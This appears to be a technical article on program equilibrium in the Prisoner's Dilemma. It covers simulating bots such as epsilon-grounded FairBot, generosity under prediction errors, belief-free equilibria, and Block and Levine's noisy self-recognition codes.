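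If a simulated run may go wrong, the program needs several independent runs, but then the simulations may never finish. Suppose epsilon-grounded FairBot cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent twice. Against a copy, each run usually starts two more, so simulations multiply faster than they end. Cooper and colleagues study this problem in three-player games, where a program may simulate both opponents. Their calculation implies that the two-run FairBot finishes against its copy with probability ε/(1 − ε), or about 1% when ε is 0.01.

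Repeated runs are safe when only one program simulates. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, doubling it to $6. Player 2 can then keep it all or return $4. Suppose player 2's program keeps everything with probability q. If player 1's program simulates it once and sends the money only if the simulation returns $4, player 2 earns (1 − q)(2 + 4q) dollars on average. This reaches $2.25 when q is 1/4, so player 2 earns more by sometimes keeping everything than by always returning $4, which earns $2. If player 1's program requires two independent simulations to return $4, player 2 earns (1 − q)²(2 + 4q) dollars on average. This is never more than $2, so player 2 does best to return $4 every time.

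### Putting simulations on a timetable

Cooper and colleagues found a way for programs to simulate each other many times and still finish. Each program receives an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first number below ε. If there are none, the program is in round one and plays its opening action. If there are ten, it is in round eleven and simulates every program, including itself, in each of the ten earlier rounds.

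The real program puts a simulated program in an earlier round by passing it the same list with some numbers removed from the front. All the simulations stop at the same number, so none can go deeper than the count allows. Many of the simulations are duplicates, and the expected running time is finite if the programs store results instead of recomputing them.

The program now has a complete simulated history and can use strategies that the original recipe excluded. The choice of strategy makes a large difference when there are errors. This table gives the cooperation rate between two copies when ε and the visible execution error are both 0.01, assuming that the two programs' flips are independent:

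| Strategy | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 0.340 |
| Tit for tat | 0.664 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.971 |

Under grim trigger, one flip ends cooperation for the rest of the simulated history. Under win-stay, lose-shift, a flip causes one round of mutual defection, and then both programs return to cooperating. However, two win-stay, lose-shift programs are not quite an equilibrium with the running payoffs, even without errors. DefectBot gets 3 and 1 in alternate rounds against this strategy, for an average of about 2.005, slightly more than the 2 from cooperating.

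A program can do better still if the rules fix the line of code that causes the flips and that line draws on the list of random numbers. The program supplied the numbers for its own simulations, so it can work out which defections were accidents and ignore only those. Both programs then choose to cooperate every time, and each actually cooperates 99% of the time.

The timetable also allows independent runs of the same round. Cooper and colleagues sketch a program that uses them, but only conjecture its main properties. Suppose each program runs its opponent three times in the previous round and copies the majority action. If it misreads each run with probability 1%, cooperation stays at about 99.97% however long the chain is, because each majority vote corrects most of the errors from earlier in the chain. With a 10% error rate, cooperation stays above 94%. With an error rate above 1/6, voting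 corrects too few errors to stop them from accumulating, and cooperation in long chains falls towards 1/2.

Taking a majority vote has two drawbacks. The number of runs triples with every round, so ten rounds require 59,049 runs at the lowest level alone. Storing results doesn't help because the runs must be independent. The vote also misses occasional deliberate defection. If ε is very small and there are no errors, an opponent that defects 9% of the time earns about 2.04.

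### Sharing random numbers

Cooper and colleagues get their strongest result when all the programs receive the same list of random numbers. Every program is then in the same round and simulates the same history, as if the players were playing a repeated game. In any game, these programs can achieve in equilibrium any average payoffs the players could reach by coordinating their actions, as long as each player gets more than the others could limit them to.

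Without a shared list, each program uses its own numbers for all its simulations, so the history it simulates is consistent but differs from those the other players simulate. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld describes two players who each simulate a third player, Alice. One sees her defect and prepares to join the other in punishing her, but the other has seen only cooperation and keeps cooperating.

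Cooper and colleagues use an example of three pirates dividing 30 pieces of gold to show how a lack of shared random numbers can prevent cooperation. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the cooperators with nothing, but if the other two both hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9. With shared random numbers, the pirates can cooperate in equilibrium. Without them, pirate 1 can submit a program that defects with probability 3/4. The other two detect this independently, so they often fail to respond together. However they respond, pirate 1 averages at least 10.65 pieces, more than the 10 from cooperating.

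Cleverer simulation can't solve this problem. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, programs that learn about each other only by running each other can't achieve every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem. Each such program is effectively in a random round, and it can detect a change in another program's behaviour only if the change began in an earlier round. So one of the pirates can always profit by starting to defect late enough.

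The Prisoner's Dilemma with the running payoffs doesn't have this difficulty. Each player's payoff is the sum of a part that depends on their own action and a part that depends on their opponent's, so it doesn't matter whether the two actions are coordinated. For all such games, Cooper and colleagues prove that programs with separate lists can achieve any payoffs the players could reach by randomising independently, again provided each player gets more than the others could hold them to.

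Sharing random numbers therefore doesn't by itself raise the cooperation rates with errors calculated above, and it doesn't let a program foresee its opponent's actual move. If a program passed on the complete list, its simulated opponent would be in the same round as the program, and the regress would start again. To avoid this, the program has to remove at least one number, so it always simulates an earlier round, where different errors may occur.

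A shared list can reduce cooperation if the errors come from another source. Each program also has private random numbers, and the programs in the main theorem punish any use of them as a deviation. If every program must contain an error line that uses its private numbers, each appears to deviate in every simulated round, so both choose to defect except in round one. With ε and ν at 0.01, they cooperate only about 2% of the time, far less than epsilon-grounded FairBot. Oesterheld agrees with Filan that the rule against private randomness may be too strict, and suggests that it may be unnecessary in games where such randomness does little harm.

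The players also have to obtain a shared list and agree on how to use it. Cooper and colleagues suggest that each author put a random string of bits in their program. The programs combine the strings and generate the list from the result. If one author chooses a string uniformly at random, the other can't bias the combination. But a finite string can produce only finitely many lists, so there must be a last possible round. A program that can detect it is in that round can defect safely, because no other program is simulating it. Longer strings make this harder to exploit. If the programs use different public sources by mistake, they again simulate separate histories.

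## Do prediction errors favour generous programs?

A simulating program that mispredicts its opponent may defect against a program that was going to cooperate. Players of repeated games face the same problem after a mistaken move, and the usual remedy is to forgive some defections. Programs can do this too, and two forgiving copies cooperate more often than two strict ones. It is less clear whether an author would want to submit a forgiving program, or whether the other author would still have a reason to cooperate with it.

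### Forgiveness in noisy repeated games

Suppose two players use tit for tat and player 1 defects once by accident. In the next round player 2 retaliates, while player 1 copies player 2's earlier cooperation. Player 1 then retaliates in turn, and the players keep alternating defections, averaging 1.5 a round instead of 2. Another accident may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. Over a long game the four possible outcomes become equally common, so the average is still 1.5, no matter how rare the accidents are.

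*Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) describes a program that tries to tell accidental moves from intentional ones. It learns rules that seem to describe the other player's behaviour. When a move breaks one of these rules, the program acts for a few rounds as if the rule still held, and drops the rule only if the odd behaviour persists. In a 2005 tournament with 165 programs, where noise flipped 10% of moves, its best version came third. The two programs ahead of it each had a team of accomplice programs that fed it points.

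Generous tit for tat cooperates after the other player cooperates, and after a defection it still cooperates with probability g. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2015) credits the strategy to Per Molander (1985) and to Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund (1992). If g is too high, the other player could exploit it.

An opponent might defect once and then go back to cooperating. This gains T − R at once, but with probability 1 − g it brings retaliation in the next round, when the opponent gets S instead of R. It doesn't pay if (1 − g)(R − S) is at least T − R. Alternatively, the opponent might defect in every round, for an average of gT + (1 − g)P. That doesn't pay if the average is no more than R. The highest safe generosity is therefore the smaller of

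1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P).

This assumes patient players and very rare errors. With the running payoffs, both expressions equal 1/2. With the tournament's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, they are 1/3 and 1/2, so the limit is 1/3. If players misread 1% of moves, two ordinary tit-for-tat players cooperate half the time in the long run, while two players with g at 1/2 cooperate 99% of the time.

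Contrite tit for tat recovers from accidental defections without forgiving at random. It builds on a 1986 idea of Robert Sugden's, in which every player has a good or a bad standing. Someone who defects against a player in good standing falls into bad standing, and recovers by cooperating. A contrite player who defects by accident therefore cooperates in the next round and accepts the retaliation, after which both players cooperate again. But this works only if they agree about who defected. If player 2 misreads player 1's cooperation as defection, player 2 retaliates, player 1 takes this for an unprovoked defection, and the alternating retaliation starts again. Mispredictions between programs are like these misreadings, because only the program that misread the simulation has the wrong result.

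People also become more forgiving when they know that moves can go wrong. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas by computer. After each round the game continued with probability 7/8. In the main treatments the computer flipped each move with probability 1/8, and players learned their partner's actual move but not the intended one. Cooperating gave the partner 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times what it cost. (The game with a ratio of 2 is the running example on a different scale.)

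At a ratio of 1.5, no equilibrium involves cooperation, and players cooperated 32% of the time. At the three higher ratios, they cooperated between 49% and 61% of the time. At those higher ratios, players cooperated in 63% to 77% of the rounds immediately after a partner's first defection, compared with 13% to 42% in similar games without errors. Few used ordinary tit for tat. The most common cooperative strategies included tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, and versions of grim trigger that wait for two or three rounds with defections before retaliating. A low error rate did not visibly reduce cooperation. At the ratio of 4, players cooperated 78% of the time without errors, 82% with an error rate of 1/16, and 59% with an error rate of 1/8.

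This leniency isn't quite the same as generosity. With the experiment's error and continuation rates, the reasoning above implies that a generous tit-for-tat player in the treatment matching the running example could forgive at most about 24% of defections before the partner gained by defecting. Participants forgave a first defection much more often than that, but many stopped cooperating when the defections continued. A program that runs its opponent only once can't distinguish an isolated defection from a repeated one, but the timetabled programs of Cooper and colleagues can because they simulate a whole history. An opponent can still exploit tit for two tats by defecting every other round, which avoids retaliation and yields an average payoff of 2.5.

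### Why grounding is a form of generosity

Epsilon-grounded FairBot skips its simulation and cooperates with probability ε. Consider another program that always runs its opponent, cooperates if it predicts cooperation, and forgives a predicted defection with probability g. If each predicts cooperation with probability s, they cooperate with these probabilities:

- epsilon-grounded FairBot: ε + (1 − ε)s
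- the forgiving program: s + g(1 − s), which equals g + (1 − g)s

The two are the same when ε equals g. Flipping the coin before or after the simulation leads to the same action, because the coin changes the action only when the simulation predicts a defection.

The order of simulating and flipping the coin does matter for halting, because two copies that always simulate first never finish. A forgiving program therefore has to flip its coin first, which makes it epsilon-grounded FairBot. The same probability ε then ends the chain of simulations and determines how many false alarms the program ignores.

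A program's grounding probability ε and any separate probability h of forgiving predicted defections act together as a single generosity of 1 − (1 − ε)(1 − h). If both are 10%, for example, the program's generosity is 19%. From here on, g is this total.

### When it pays to cooperate with a generous program

Suppose player 2 submits a generous program that misreads its opponent with probability η, and player 1 submits a program that cooperates against it with probability c. Player 2's program predicts cooperation with probability η + (1 − 2η)c, so it cooperates with probability

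g + (1 − g)[η + (1 − 2η)c].

If player 1 switches from never cooperating to always cooperating, this probability rises by (1 − g)(1 − 2η), which we can call the program's responsiveness. Cooperating costs player 1 one point, and player 2's cooperation is worth two, so cooperating pays if

(1 − g)(1 − 2η) > 1/2.

The 1/2 is the ratio of the cost of cooperating to its benefit. (This condition and the calculations that follow from it come from the definitions, and are not published results.)

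Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, found a similar threshold for players who learn by small adjustments. Each player chooses a number, and their chance of cooperating depends on that number plus γ times the opponent's. They prove that when both players start out cooperating about half the time, selfish adjustments lead towards cooperation if γ is above (T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S), and towards defection if it is below. With the running payoffs, this threshold is also 1/2. But the rules of their game fix γ, while a program's author can choose how responsive the program is. Todorov and colleagues leave noisy transparency for later work.

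When players are free to choose any program, a program may not be the best response to itself. In the earlier example, where g and η are both 1%, responsiveness is 0.97, so player 1 has a strong reason to cooperate with player 2's program. But a copy of that program is a poor way to cooperate. Two copies cooperate only about 67% of the time, as the previous section showed, and earn 1.67 each, while CooperateBot earns 1.98 against the same program.

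The copy does worse because it retaliates after false alarms. Each defection gains player 1 a point but lowers player 2's chance of cooperating by 0.97, which reduces player 1's expected payoff by 1.94. The net loss is 0.94 per defection, and since the copy defects about a third of the time, this averages out to the gap of 0.31 between the two payoffs. Without errors, the copy would always cooperate, as CooperateBot does, and there would be no gap.

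So player 1 should submit CooperateBot. But against CooperateBot, player 2's program would earn about 2.01, while DefectBot would earn 3. Once player 2 switches to DefectBot, player 1 should defect as well, so an error rate of one in a hundred readings is enough to break the equilibrium.

### The one level of generosity that lasts

The same reasoning applies at other levels of generosity. If responsiveness is above 1/2, the best reply is to cooperate every time, which a program that sometimes reacts to false alarms doesn't do. If it is below 1/2, the best reply is never to cooperate. Two copies can therefore be in equilibrium only if responsiveness is exactly 1/2, which requires a generosity of

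g* = 1 − (1/2)/(1 − 2η).

At g* the cooperation rate between two copies is always g* + 1/2.

| Misprediction rate η | Generosity g* | Cooperation rate | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.490 | 0.990 | 1.990 |
| 0.05 | 0.444 | 0.944 | 1.944 |
| 0.10 | 0.375 | 0.875 | 1.875 |
| 0.20 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 1.667 |

When η is zero, any positive g up to 1/2 gives an equilibrium in which both programs always cooperate. When errors are possible, only g* remains, and as they become rarer, g* approaches 1/2, the same limit as for generous tit for tat. Very rare errors therefore favour generosity, because they select the highest of the levels that are stable without errors. This resembles Selten's test, with mispredictions in place of wrong submissions.

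A program that makes more errors needs to be less generous, because misreading already weakens the link between what the opponent does and how the program responds. When η is 1/4, the formula gives g* = 0, so the program never cooperates outright and therefore never finishes simulating its copy. Above 1/4, the opponent always gains by defecting.

That limit depends on the payoffs and on how the program reads its opponent. If cooperation were worth four times its cost, as in one treatment of the experiment, programs could tolerate error rates up to 3/8. If misreadings are independent, reading the same output three times and taking the majority would reduce an error rate of 30% to 21.6%, at which two copies can cooperate about 62% of the time.

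Visible execution errors give the same formula with ν in place of η. The cooperation rate at g* is then 1 − 2ν, or 90% if each program must contain a line that flips 5% of its actions. Invisible execution errors don't change which programs are in equilibrium, so any positive generosity up to 1/2 still gives an equilibrium.

A player who isn't sure of the error rate has to guess g*. Suppose player 2 expects a rate of 5% and chooses a generosity of 0.444. If the true rate is 6%, responsiveness falls slightly below 1/2, so a player 1 who knows this submits DefectBot and player 2 gets 0.52. If the true rate is 4%, player 1 does best with CooperateBot and player 2 gets 2.02. It seems safer to be slightly too strict than slightly too generous. If both players choose 0.40 when the rate is 5%, they still cooperate 93% of the time. The opposite was true of Threshold FairBot, since a threshold slightly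 too strict for the error rate destroyed cooperation completely.

Duclaux and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about generosity and poor information. In their model of partial transparency, each program receives a list of programs its opponent might be, with a probability for each. It cooperates if the programs it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α. They call α the program's caution, so a low α is a kind of generosity. They measure transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes.

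With eight programs and a caution of 0.5, an equilibrium with full cooperation first appears at a transparency of 0.14 if the information is about behaviour, and 0.07 if it is about source code. Raising the caution to 0.8 raises the behavioural threshold to 0.48. Programs with a caution of 1 need full transparency. Generous programs can therefore cooperate with less information, whereas simulating programs have to become less generous as their predictions get worse.

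The difference is in the kind of error. In Duclaux and colleagues' model, a program always receives the same information about a given opponent. That information may be vague, but it never causes a false alarm in one game and not in the next. Two programs that cooperate with each other therefore do so in every game, and neither author would gain by replacing a program with CooperateBot. When errors are random, some defections always remain, and each author must be willing to let the program defect in those cases.

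### An equilibrium that rests on indifference

At g*, that willingness comes from indifference. Suppose η is 5% and player 2 submits a program with generosity 0.444. Player 2's program cooperates 97.2% of the time against CooperateBot and 47.2% of the time against DefectBot, but player 1 earns 1.944 with either, because the gain from defecting exactly cancels the loss from player 2 cooperating less often. Player 1 also earns 1.944 with any other program, but player 2's payoff ranges from 0.53 against DefectBot to 2.03 against CooperateBot.

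Economists know equilibria like this from repeated games with private monitoring, where each player receives a private and imperfect signal of what the other did. In one standard case, which matches our misreading, each player observes the other's move correctly with a fixed probability and otherwise observes the opposite. Working out a best reply in such games is hard because a player would need to know what the other has seen. *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004) studies equilibria that avoid this problem. In these equilibria, each player's plan for the rest of the game is optimal whatever has happened so far and whatever that player believes the other has seen.

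Michele Piccione, and separately Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki, had used such equilibria in 2002 to show that patient players can cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma when monitoring is almost perfect. With the running payoffs, generous tit for tat at the right level of generosity is a simple example. A player's move affects only the opponent's next move, and the expected loss from retaliation equals the gain from defecting, so every plan is a best reply. Ely and colleagues find that these equilibria support a large set of payoffs, though in most games other than the Prisoner's Dilemma they can't support all the payoffs that a folk theorem would include.

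One objection is that indifferent players have no reason to randomise in exactly the right way. John Harsanyi answered this in 1973 for ordinary mixed strategies. If small private considerations affect each player's payoffs, each can have a definite reason for every choice and still look random to everyone else. *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2008) tests whether this answer works for Ely and Välimäki's strategies, which remember only one round. It adds a small private shock to each player's payoffs in every round of a game without observation errors. For almost all distributions of the shocks, the original strategies are not the limit of equilibria in which players remember one round. The original strategies can be recovered only if players have unlimited memory.

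Against generous tit for tat, a player's move brings the same response whatever the opponent did last. A player with even a slight preference between the two moves should therefore act on it and ignore the opponent's last move. But if players ignore each other's moves, neither has a reason to cooperate.

The same thing can happen with programs. Suppose each author has a tiny private preference for cooperating or defecting. Against a program with generosity g*, those who prefer cooperating will submit CooperateBot and those who prefer defecting will submit DefectBot, so none of them will submit the generous program that was supposed to be in equilibrium with itself. This doesn't rule out more complicated programs that respond to a long simulated history, for which the result about unlimited memory may be relevant.

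*Instability of Belief-Free Equilibria* (Heller, 2017) raises a different objection. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a small group using any other strategy does worse than the rest of the population. Heller proves that a belief-free equilibrium can be evolutionarily stable only if the players play an equilibrium of the one-shot game in every round, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

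The other belief-free equilibria in the Prisoner's Dilemma fail an even weaker test. Heller describes a path on which players first switch to defecting whenever defection is among their optimal moves. These players do better than the original population at every stage, and players who always defect can then replace them. For our programs this path has one step, because defecting is always optimal against g*.

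Suppose 1% of authors submit DefectBot, the rest submit the program with generosity g*, and η is 5%. Both programs earn 1.944 against the generous program, but against DefectBot, DefectBot earns 1 and the generous program earns 0.53. DefectBot therefore earns about 0.005 more on average, and its lead grows as it becomes more common.

A rare group with a different level of generosity would not spread in this way. Stricter programs reward cooperation, and g* cooperates with them more than they do with each other. More generous programs reward defection, and g* cooperates with them less than they do with each other. g* does better in both cases, so it is vulnerable specifically to programs like DefectBot.

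Heller also cites a contrary result by Takuo Sugaya and Satoru Takahashi, who showed that, in general, only belief-free equilibria survive small changes in how players observe each other. Heller concludes that defection may be the only outcome of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that is robust to changes in both observation and the population. For programs, a small change in η changes g* only slightly, so there is always a cooperative equilibrium nearby, but authors would have to rewrite their programs to reach it.

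Belief-free equilibria have little experimental support as a description of how people behave. Heller mentions a 2013 study by Matsushima, Tanaka and Toyama in which people retaliated more severely when they could observe each other more accurately. The formula for g* implies the opposite, since the probability of retaliating after an observed defection, 1 − g*, falls from 62.5% to 51% as the error rate falls from 10% to 1%.

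Cooperation can be more stable if both players tend to see the same errors. Heller surveys several equilibria, some of them evolutionarily stable, that rely on the two players' signals being closely correlated. Programs could approximate this if their mistakes were reproducible, because a program could then work out when its opponent would misread it, which it couldn't do if the mistakes were independent and random.

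### Which Prisoner's Dilemmas allow cooperation

So far, the gain from defecting has been the same whether the opponent cooperates (T − R) or defects (P − S). In the running example, both gains are 1. In other Prisoner's Dilemmas they can differ, and economists call the game offensive if T − R is larger and defensive if P − S is larger.

Heller and Mohlin's *Observations on Cooperation* (2018), the published version of their 2015 paper, shows how much this can matter. In their model, members of a large population meet at random to play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Before choosing, each sees a sample of k actions that the partner took against other people. A small fraction of the population follows fixed strategies that may be far from optimal, rather like people who submit the wrong program. Heller and Mohlin adapt Selten's test by letting this fraction approach zero.

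In offensive games, always defecting is the only equilibrium that passes, under a mild condition on the fixed strategies. Players in these games gain more by defecting against players who are likely to cooperate, so they defect against cooperators and spare defectors. A player who always defects is therefore treated at least as well as everyone else, and also gains directly from defecting.

In defensive games, cooperation can pass the test if people see at least two of their partner's past actions. Everybody cooperates if the sample shows no defections, and everybody defects if it shows two or more. If it shows exactly one, some people defect and others cooperate. Heller and Mohlin show that this is essentially the only way to sustain full cooperation. This behaviour is less forgiving than generous tit for tat, which doesn't always retaliate even after several defections.

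On the border, where the running example lies, cooperation can still pass with the same behaviour. There, Heller and Mohlin's formula for the probability of defecting after observing a single defection reduces to 1/(2k), so people who see two actions (k = 2) forgive a single defection three times out of four. An average of k future partners see each defection, so each defection leads to half a retaliation on average. The condition for g* is the same, since a defection by player 1 lowers the chance that player 2's program cooperates by 1/2.

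These results also hold if people sometimes observe the wrong action, provided that some of the fixed strategies remain. But on the border, always defecting is evolutionarily stable and none of the cooperative equilibria are. The running example therefore has cooperative equilibria that pass a version of Selten's test but can't withstand a small group of defectors, much like the program with generosity g*.

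Cooperation also depends on which events people can observe. Suppose they learn only whether there was a conflict, meaning that at least one player defected, but not who was responsible. Each defection must still cause half a retaliation on average to deter people, but a conflict now damages both players' reputations. Each conflict therefore causes one new conflict on average, so conflicts don't die out. The running example is also exactly on this border, and cooperation would collapse if defecting were slightly more tempting. Heller and Mohlin find that the best arrangement is to show people only how a partner behaved towards those who cooperated. This excuses justified retaliation, as contrite tit for tat does, and makes cooperation possible in every Prisoner's Dilemma.

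For simulating programs, the difference between offensive and defensive games is reversed. This too follows from the definitions and is not a published result. Suppose again that player 1's program cooperates with probability c. As c rises, player 2's program cooperates more often. In a defensive game, this reduces the payoff player 1 gives up by cooperating more, so player 1 does best at one extreme, with either CooperateBot or DefectBot. Two copies of a program that sometimes reacts to false alarms therefore can't be in equilibrium, however generous the program is.

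In an offensive game, by contrast, each further increase in cooperation sacrifices more payoff than the last, so a rate between the extremes can be best. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a 5% misprediction rate, two copies of a program with a generosity of about 0.31 cooperate 91% of the time, which is also the best rate for an opponent. An opponent that cooperates at this rate earns about 2.902, compared with 2.897 for CooperateBot and 2.39 for DefectBot. Small private preferences would no longer push authors to one of the extremes, and a few DefectBots would not do better than the other programs. However, a program that cooperates at random 91% of the time does equally well and would be easy to exploit if it became common.

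The two models disagree because, in Heller and Mohlin's population, a defection in the sample is evidence that this particular partner is likely to defect. In the other model, when both authors submit the intended programs, a simulated defection is only a random event or a misreading, so it gives no new information about what the opponent will do in the real game. If authors sometimes submitted DefectBot by mistake, a simulated defection would be evidence about the opponent, and retaliating would have a direct benefit in defensive games.

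## How accurately must programs recognise each other for cooperation to last?

When programs can misread what their opponents do, cooperation lasts only if each player is exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Programs that test the opponent's identity, as CliqueBot does, don't require this indifference. Their tests can be quite unreliable and still give each player a definite reason not to change programs.

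### A noisy signal of sameness

In *Codes of Conduct, Private Information, and Repeated Games*, Block and Levine (2012) study what they call self-referential games, in which players can partly recognise each other's strategies. In their simplest example, each player picks a code of conduct and then privately receives one of two signals, "same" or "different". A player receives "different" with probability a (the false-alarm rate) if the codes are the same, and with a higher probability d (the detection rate) if they differ. The two players' signals are independent.

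Consider the code that cooperates after "same" and defects after "different". It works like CliqueBot with a comparison that sometimes fails. Block and Levine use a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0, in which two players with this code average 5 − 4a each. A player who switches to always defecting gets 1 if the other player's signal reveals the switch and 6 if it doesn't, for an average of 6 − 5d. Keeping the code is therefore better if

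d > 1/5 + 4a/5.

With the running payoffs, two players with this code average 2 − a, and one who switches to defecting averages 3 − 2d. The condition becomes

d > 1/2 + a/2.

The bar is higher because cooperation is worth only twice its cost in the running example, compared with five times in Block and Levine's. If 5% of signals between copies are false alarms, the detection rate must be above 52.5%. (The results for the running payoffs here and below follow from the definitions and are not published results.)

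The condition is equivalent to 1 − d < (1 − a)/2, so the code must cooperate with strangers less than half as often as with copies. Even a high false-alarm rate can satisfy this if strangers are rarely enough mistaken for copies. Suppose CliqueBot's text has 1,000 characters, and transmission garbles each with a probability of 0.01%. About 9.5% of copies then look different, but a stranger almost never looks like a copy. Mutual CliqueBot remains an equilibrium, with a payoff of about 1.90 for each player. If transmission garbled 1% of characters, mutual CliqueBot would still be an equilibrium, but two copies would almost never recognise each other, and each player's payoff would be barely more than 1.

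### Why no small error upsets it

Any change to a player's code raises the chance of punishment from a to d, even if the new code always cooperates. If a is 5% and d is 80%, a player who keeps the code earns 1.95, one who always defects earns 1.40, and one who always cooperates earns 0.40. By contrast, CooperateBot can earn more than a copy does against a program that responds to its opponent's behaviour and sometimes misreads it.

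The equilibrium is therefore strict whenever d is above the threshold, so it passes every version of perfection. Block and Levine look for strict equilibria because they doubt that people could play the known equilibria of games with private observations, which depend on "elaborately calibrated indifference".

With the rates above, this equilibrium also survives if the opponent submits the wrong code up to about 15% of the time, whatever the wrong codes are. Any alternative code earns at least 0.55 less than the original against the right code and could gain at most 3 against a wrong one. If the opponent submits a wrong code with probability δ, the original therefore remains the best reply as long as 0.55(1 − δ) is more than 3δ. Because this condition is an inequality, small changes in a or d don't matter either, so the players don't need to know the error rates exactly.

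### How much generosity this allows

A code can also forgive. Suppose it cooperates with probability g after the signal "different". It then cooperates with a copy with probability 1 − a(1 − g) and with a stranger with probability 1 − d(1 − g). The second must still be less than half the first, which gives

g < 1 − 1/(2d − a).

If a program mistakes a copy of itself for a different program 5% of the time, and detects a different program 80% of the time, it can still afford some forgiveness. Let g be the probability that it cooperates even when it thinks its opponent is different. Two copies then form a strict equilibrium for any g below about 35%. At g = 35%, they earn 1.97 each, slightly more than the 1.95 that unforgiving copies (g = 0) earn. With perfect recognition, the limit on g is 50%, the same as for generous tit for tat.

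Identity errors therefore allow a range of generosity, whereas behaviour errors allow only one level. But identity errors give players no incentive to choose the generous end of that range. If both players use an unforgiving code, neither can gain by switching to a forgiving one, because the switch makes that player look like a stranger.

### Repeating the game

A small chance of detection does more to sustain cooperation when the players meet more than once. In a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated for a known number of rounds, standard reasoning rules out cooperation. Neither player has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

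Block and Levine add a signal before the first round. Their code defects in every round after "different". After "same", it follows grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects. There are no false alarms. The most tempting alternative is to cooperate until the last of the T rounds and then defect, which gains only 1. But if the other player's signal reveals the different code, the deviator gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round, instead of 5 in every round. The code is therefore stable if

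d > 1/(4T + 2).

This formula applies to games of two or more rounds. In a single round, the deviator would defect, and d must exceed 1/5. With the running payoffs, the same argument gives a threshold of 1/(T + 2) for two or more rounds.

| Rounds | Detection rate needed, Block and Levine's payoffs | Detection rate needed, running payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 10% | 25% |
| 10 | 2.4% | 8.3% |
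| 100 | 0.25% | 1.0% |

Block and Levine generalise this to other games. In an approximate equilibrium, nobody can gain more than a small amount by deviating, so a modest chance of detection can outweigh that gain and make the equilibrium strict. If the players are patient enough, this works for a wide range of payoffs in repeated games with private observations, even when the chance of detection is very small and stays fixed as the game gets longer. Frequent false alarms make it harder, because players must then punish each other regularly. Punishment must hurt the punisher much less than the player punished, or players would rather risk being punished than carry it out.

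Recognition can also give people a reason to act when they would otherwise have none. In another of Block and Levine's examples, people live for three periods. They can give a gift in the first, receive one in the second, and report on someone else's conduct in the third. Reporting slightly lowers a person's payoff and comes at the end of life, so ordinarily nobody would do it. But a person's code contains their plan for the third period from the start. Someone who plans to stay silent risks being recognised in the second period and losing a gift, so it can be better to plan to report honestly.

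### Comparing programs imperfectly

Programs have to get the signal from some kind of comparison. Block and Levine give a short Windows script that compares two files and cooperates if they are identical. They suggest that a program with limited time could compare a random sample of lines instead, which would make its answers noisy.

The detection rate then depends on how much the other author has changed. Suppose a program has 100 lines and an opponent submits a copy with one line changed to make it defect. A sample of n lines finds the change with probability n/100. In a single game with the payoffs from the running example, the program must check at least 51 lines to deter this change. If the same programs play ten rounds, checking nine lines is enough.

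Ignoring small differences is more dangerous. If the 1,000-character CliqueBot accepted one wrong character, it would raise fewer false alarms, recognising 99.5% of copies instead of 90.5%. But an opponent could change the single character that tells the program to cooperate and still pass the test whenever transmission garbles nothing else, which is 90.5% of the time. That opponent would earn about 2.81, whereas a CliqueBot earns about 2.00 against another CliqueBot, so tolerating even one wrong character destroys the equilibrium.

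Block and Levine consider other ways to cheat. A skilled programmer may be able to write a program that is different but looks the same to an opponent with little memory. Programmers could also hide a meaningless sequence in code that never runs, as a secret handshake that only sophisticated programs detect.

### Which programs spread by imitation

A strict equilibrium is safe from small errors, but mutual defection is also a strict equilibrium of Block and Levine's game. Their model builds on *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation* (Levine and Pesendorfer, working paper 2001, article 2007), a study of which equilibrium a population will reach in the long run.

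In Levine and Pesendorfer's model, one member of the population reconsiders their strategy each period. They nearly always adopt the best-performing strategy already in use. Occasionally they copy someone at random, and far more rarely they try a strategy that nobody is using. Levine and Pesendorfer show that the population spends almost all its time with everyone using the same strategy. A strategy is the long-run outcome if it does better than each rival whenever only those two are in use and at least half the population uses it. A rival can displace it only if at least half the population copies the rival by chance, while the winning strategy needs fewer chance copies to return.

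Suppose players recognise their own strategy perfectly, and half use CliqueBot and half use DefectBot. CliqueBot earns 2 against its copies and 1 against DefectBot, for an average of 1.5, while DefectBot earns 1. Against an equal number of CooperateBots, CliqueBot averages 2.5 and CooperateBot averages 1. Levine and Pesendorfer prove that, with perfect recognition, cooperation of this kind wins in the long run. The winning strategy may have several versions that differ only in irrelevant details. The population occasionally moves from one version to another, and users of the two versions punish each other during the change.

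If recognition is imperfect, the winning strategy responds to each signal as if half the population were strangers, even though nearly everybody uses the same strategy. Let P be the probability of a signal between copies and Q its probability between strangers. The strategy chooses the action that maximises

(P − Q) × the benefit to the other player − (P + Q) × the cost.

With the running payoffs, it cooperates only after signals that are more than three times as likely between copies as between strangers. For the signals "same" and "different", cooperation therefore wins in the long run only if d is above 2/3 + a/3. This is a stricter condition than the one for equilibrium:

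| False-alarm rate a | Detection rate needed for an equilibrium | Detection rate needed in the long run | Payoff to two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 66.7% | 2.00 |
| 5% | 52.5% | 68.3% | 1.95 |
| 10% | 55% | 70% | 1.90 |
| 30% | 65% | 76.7% | 1.70 |

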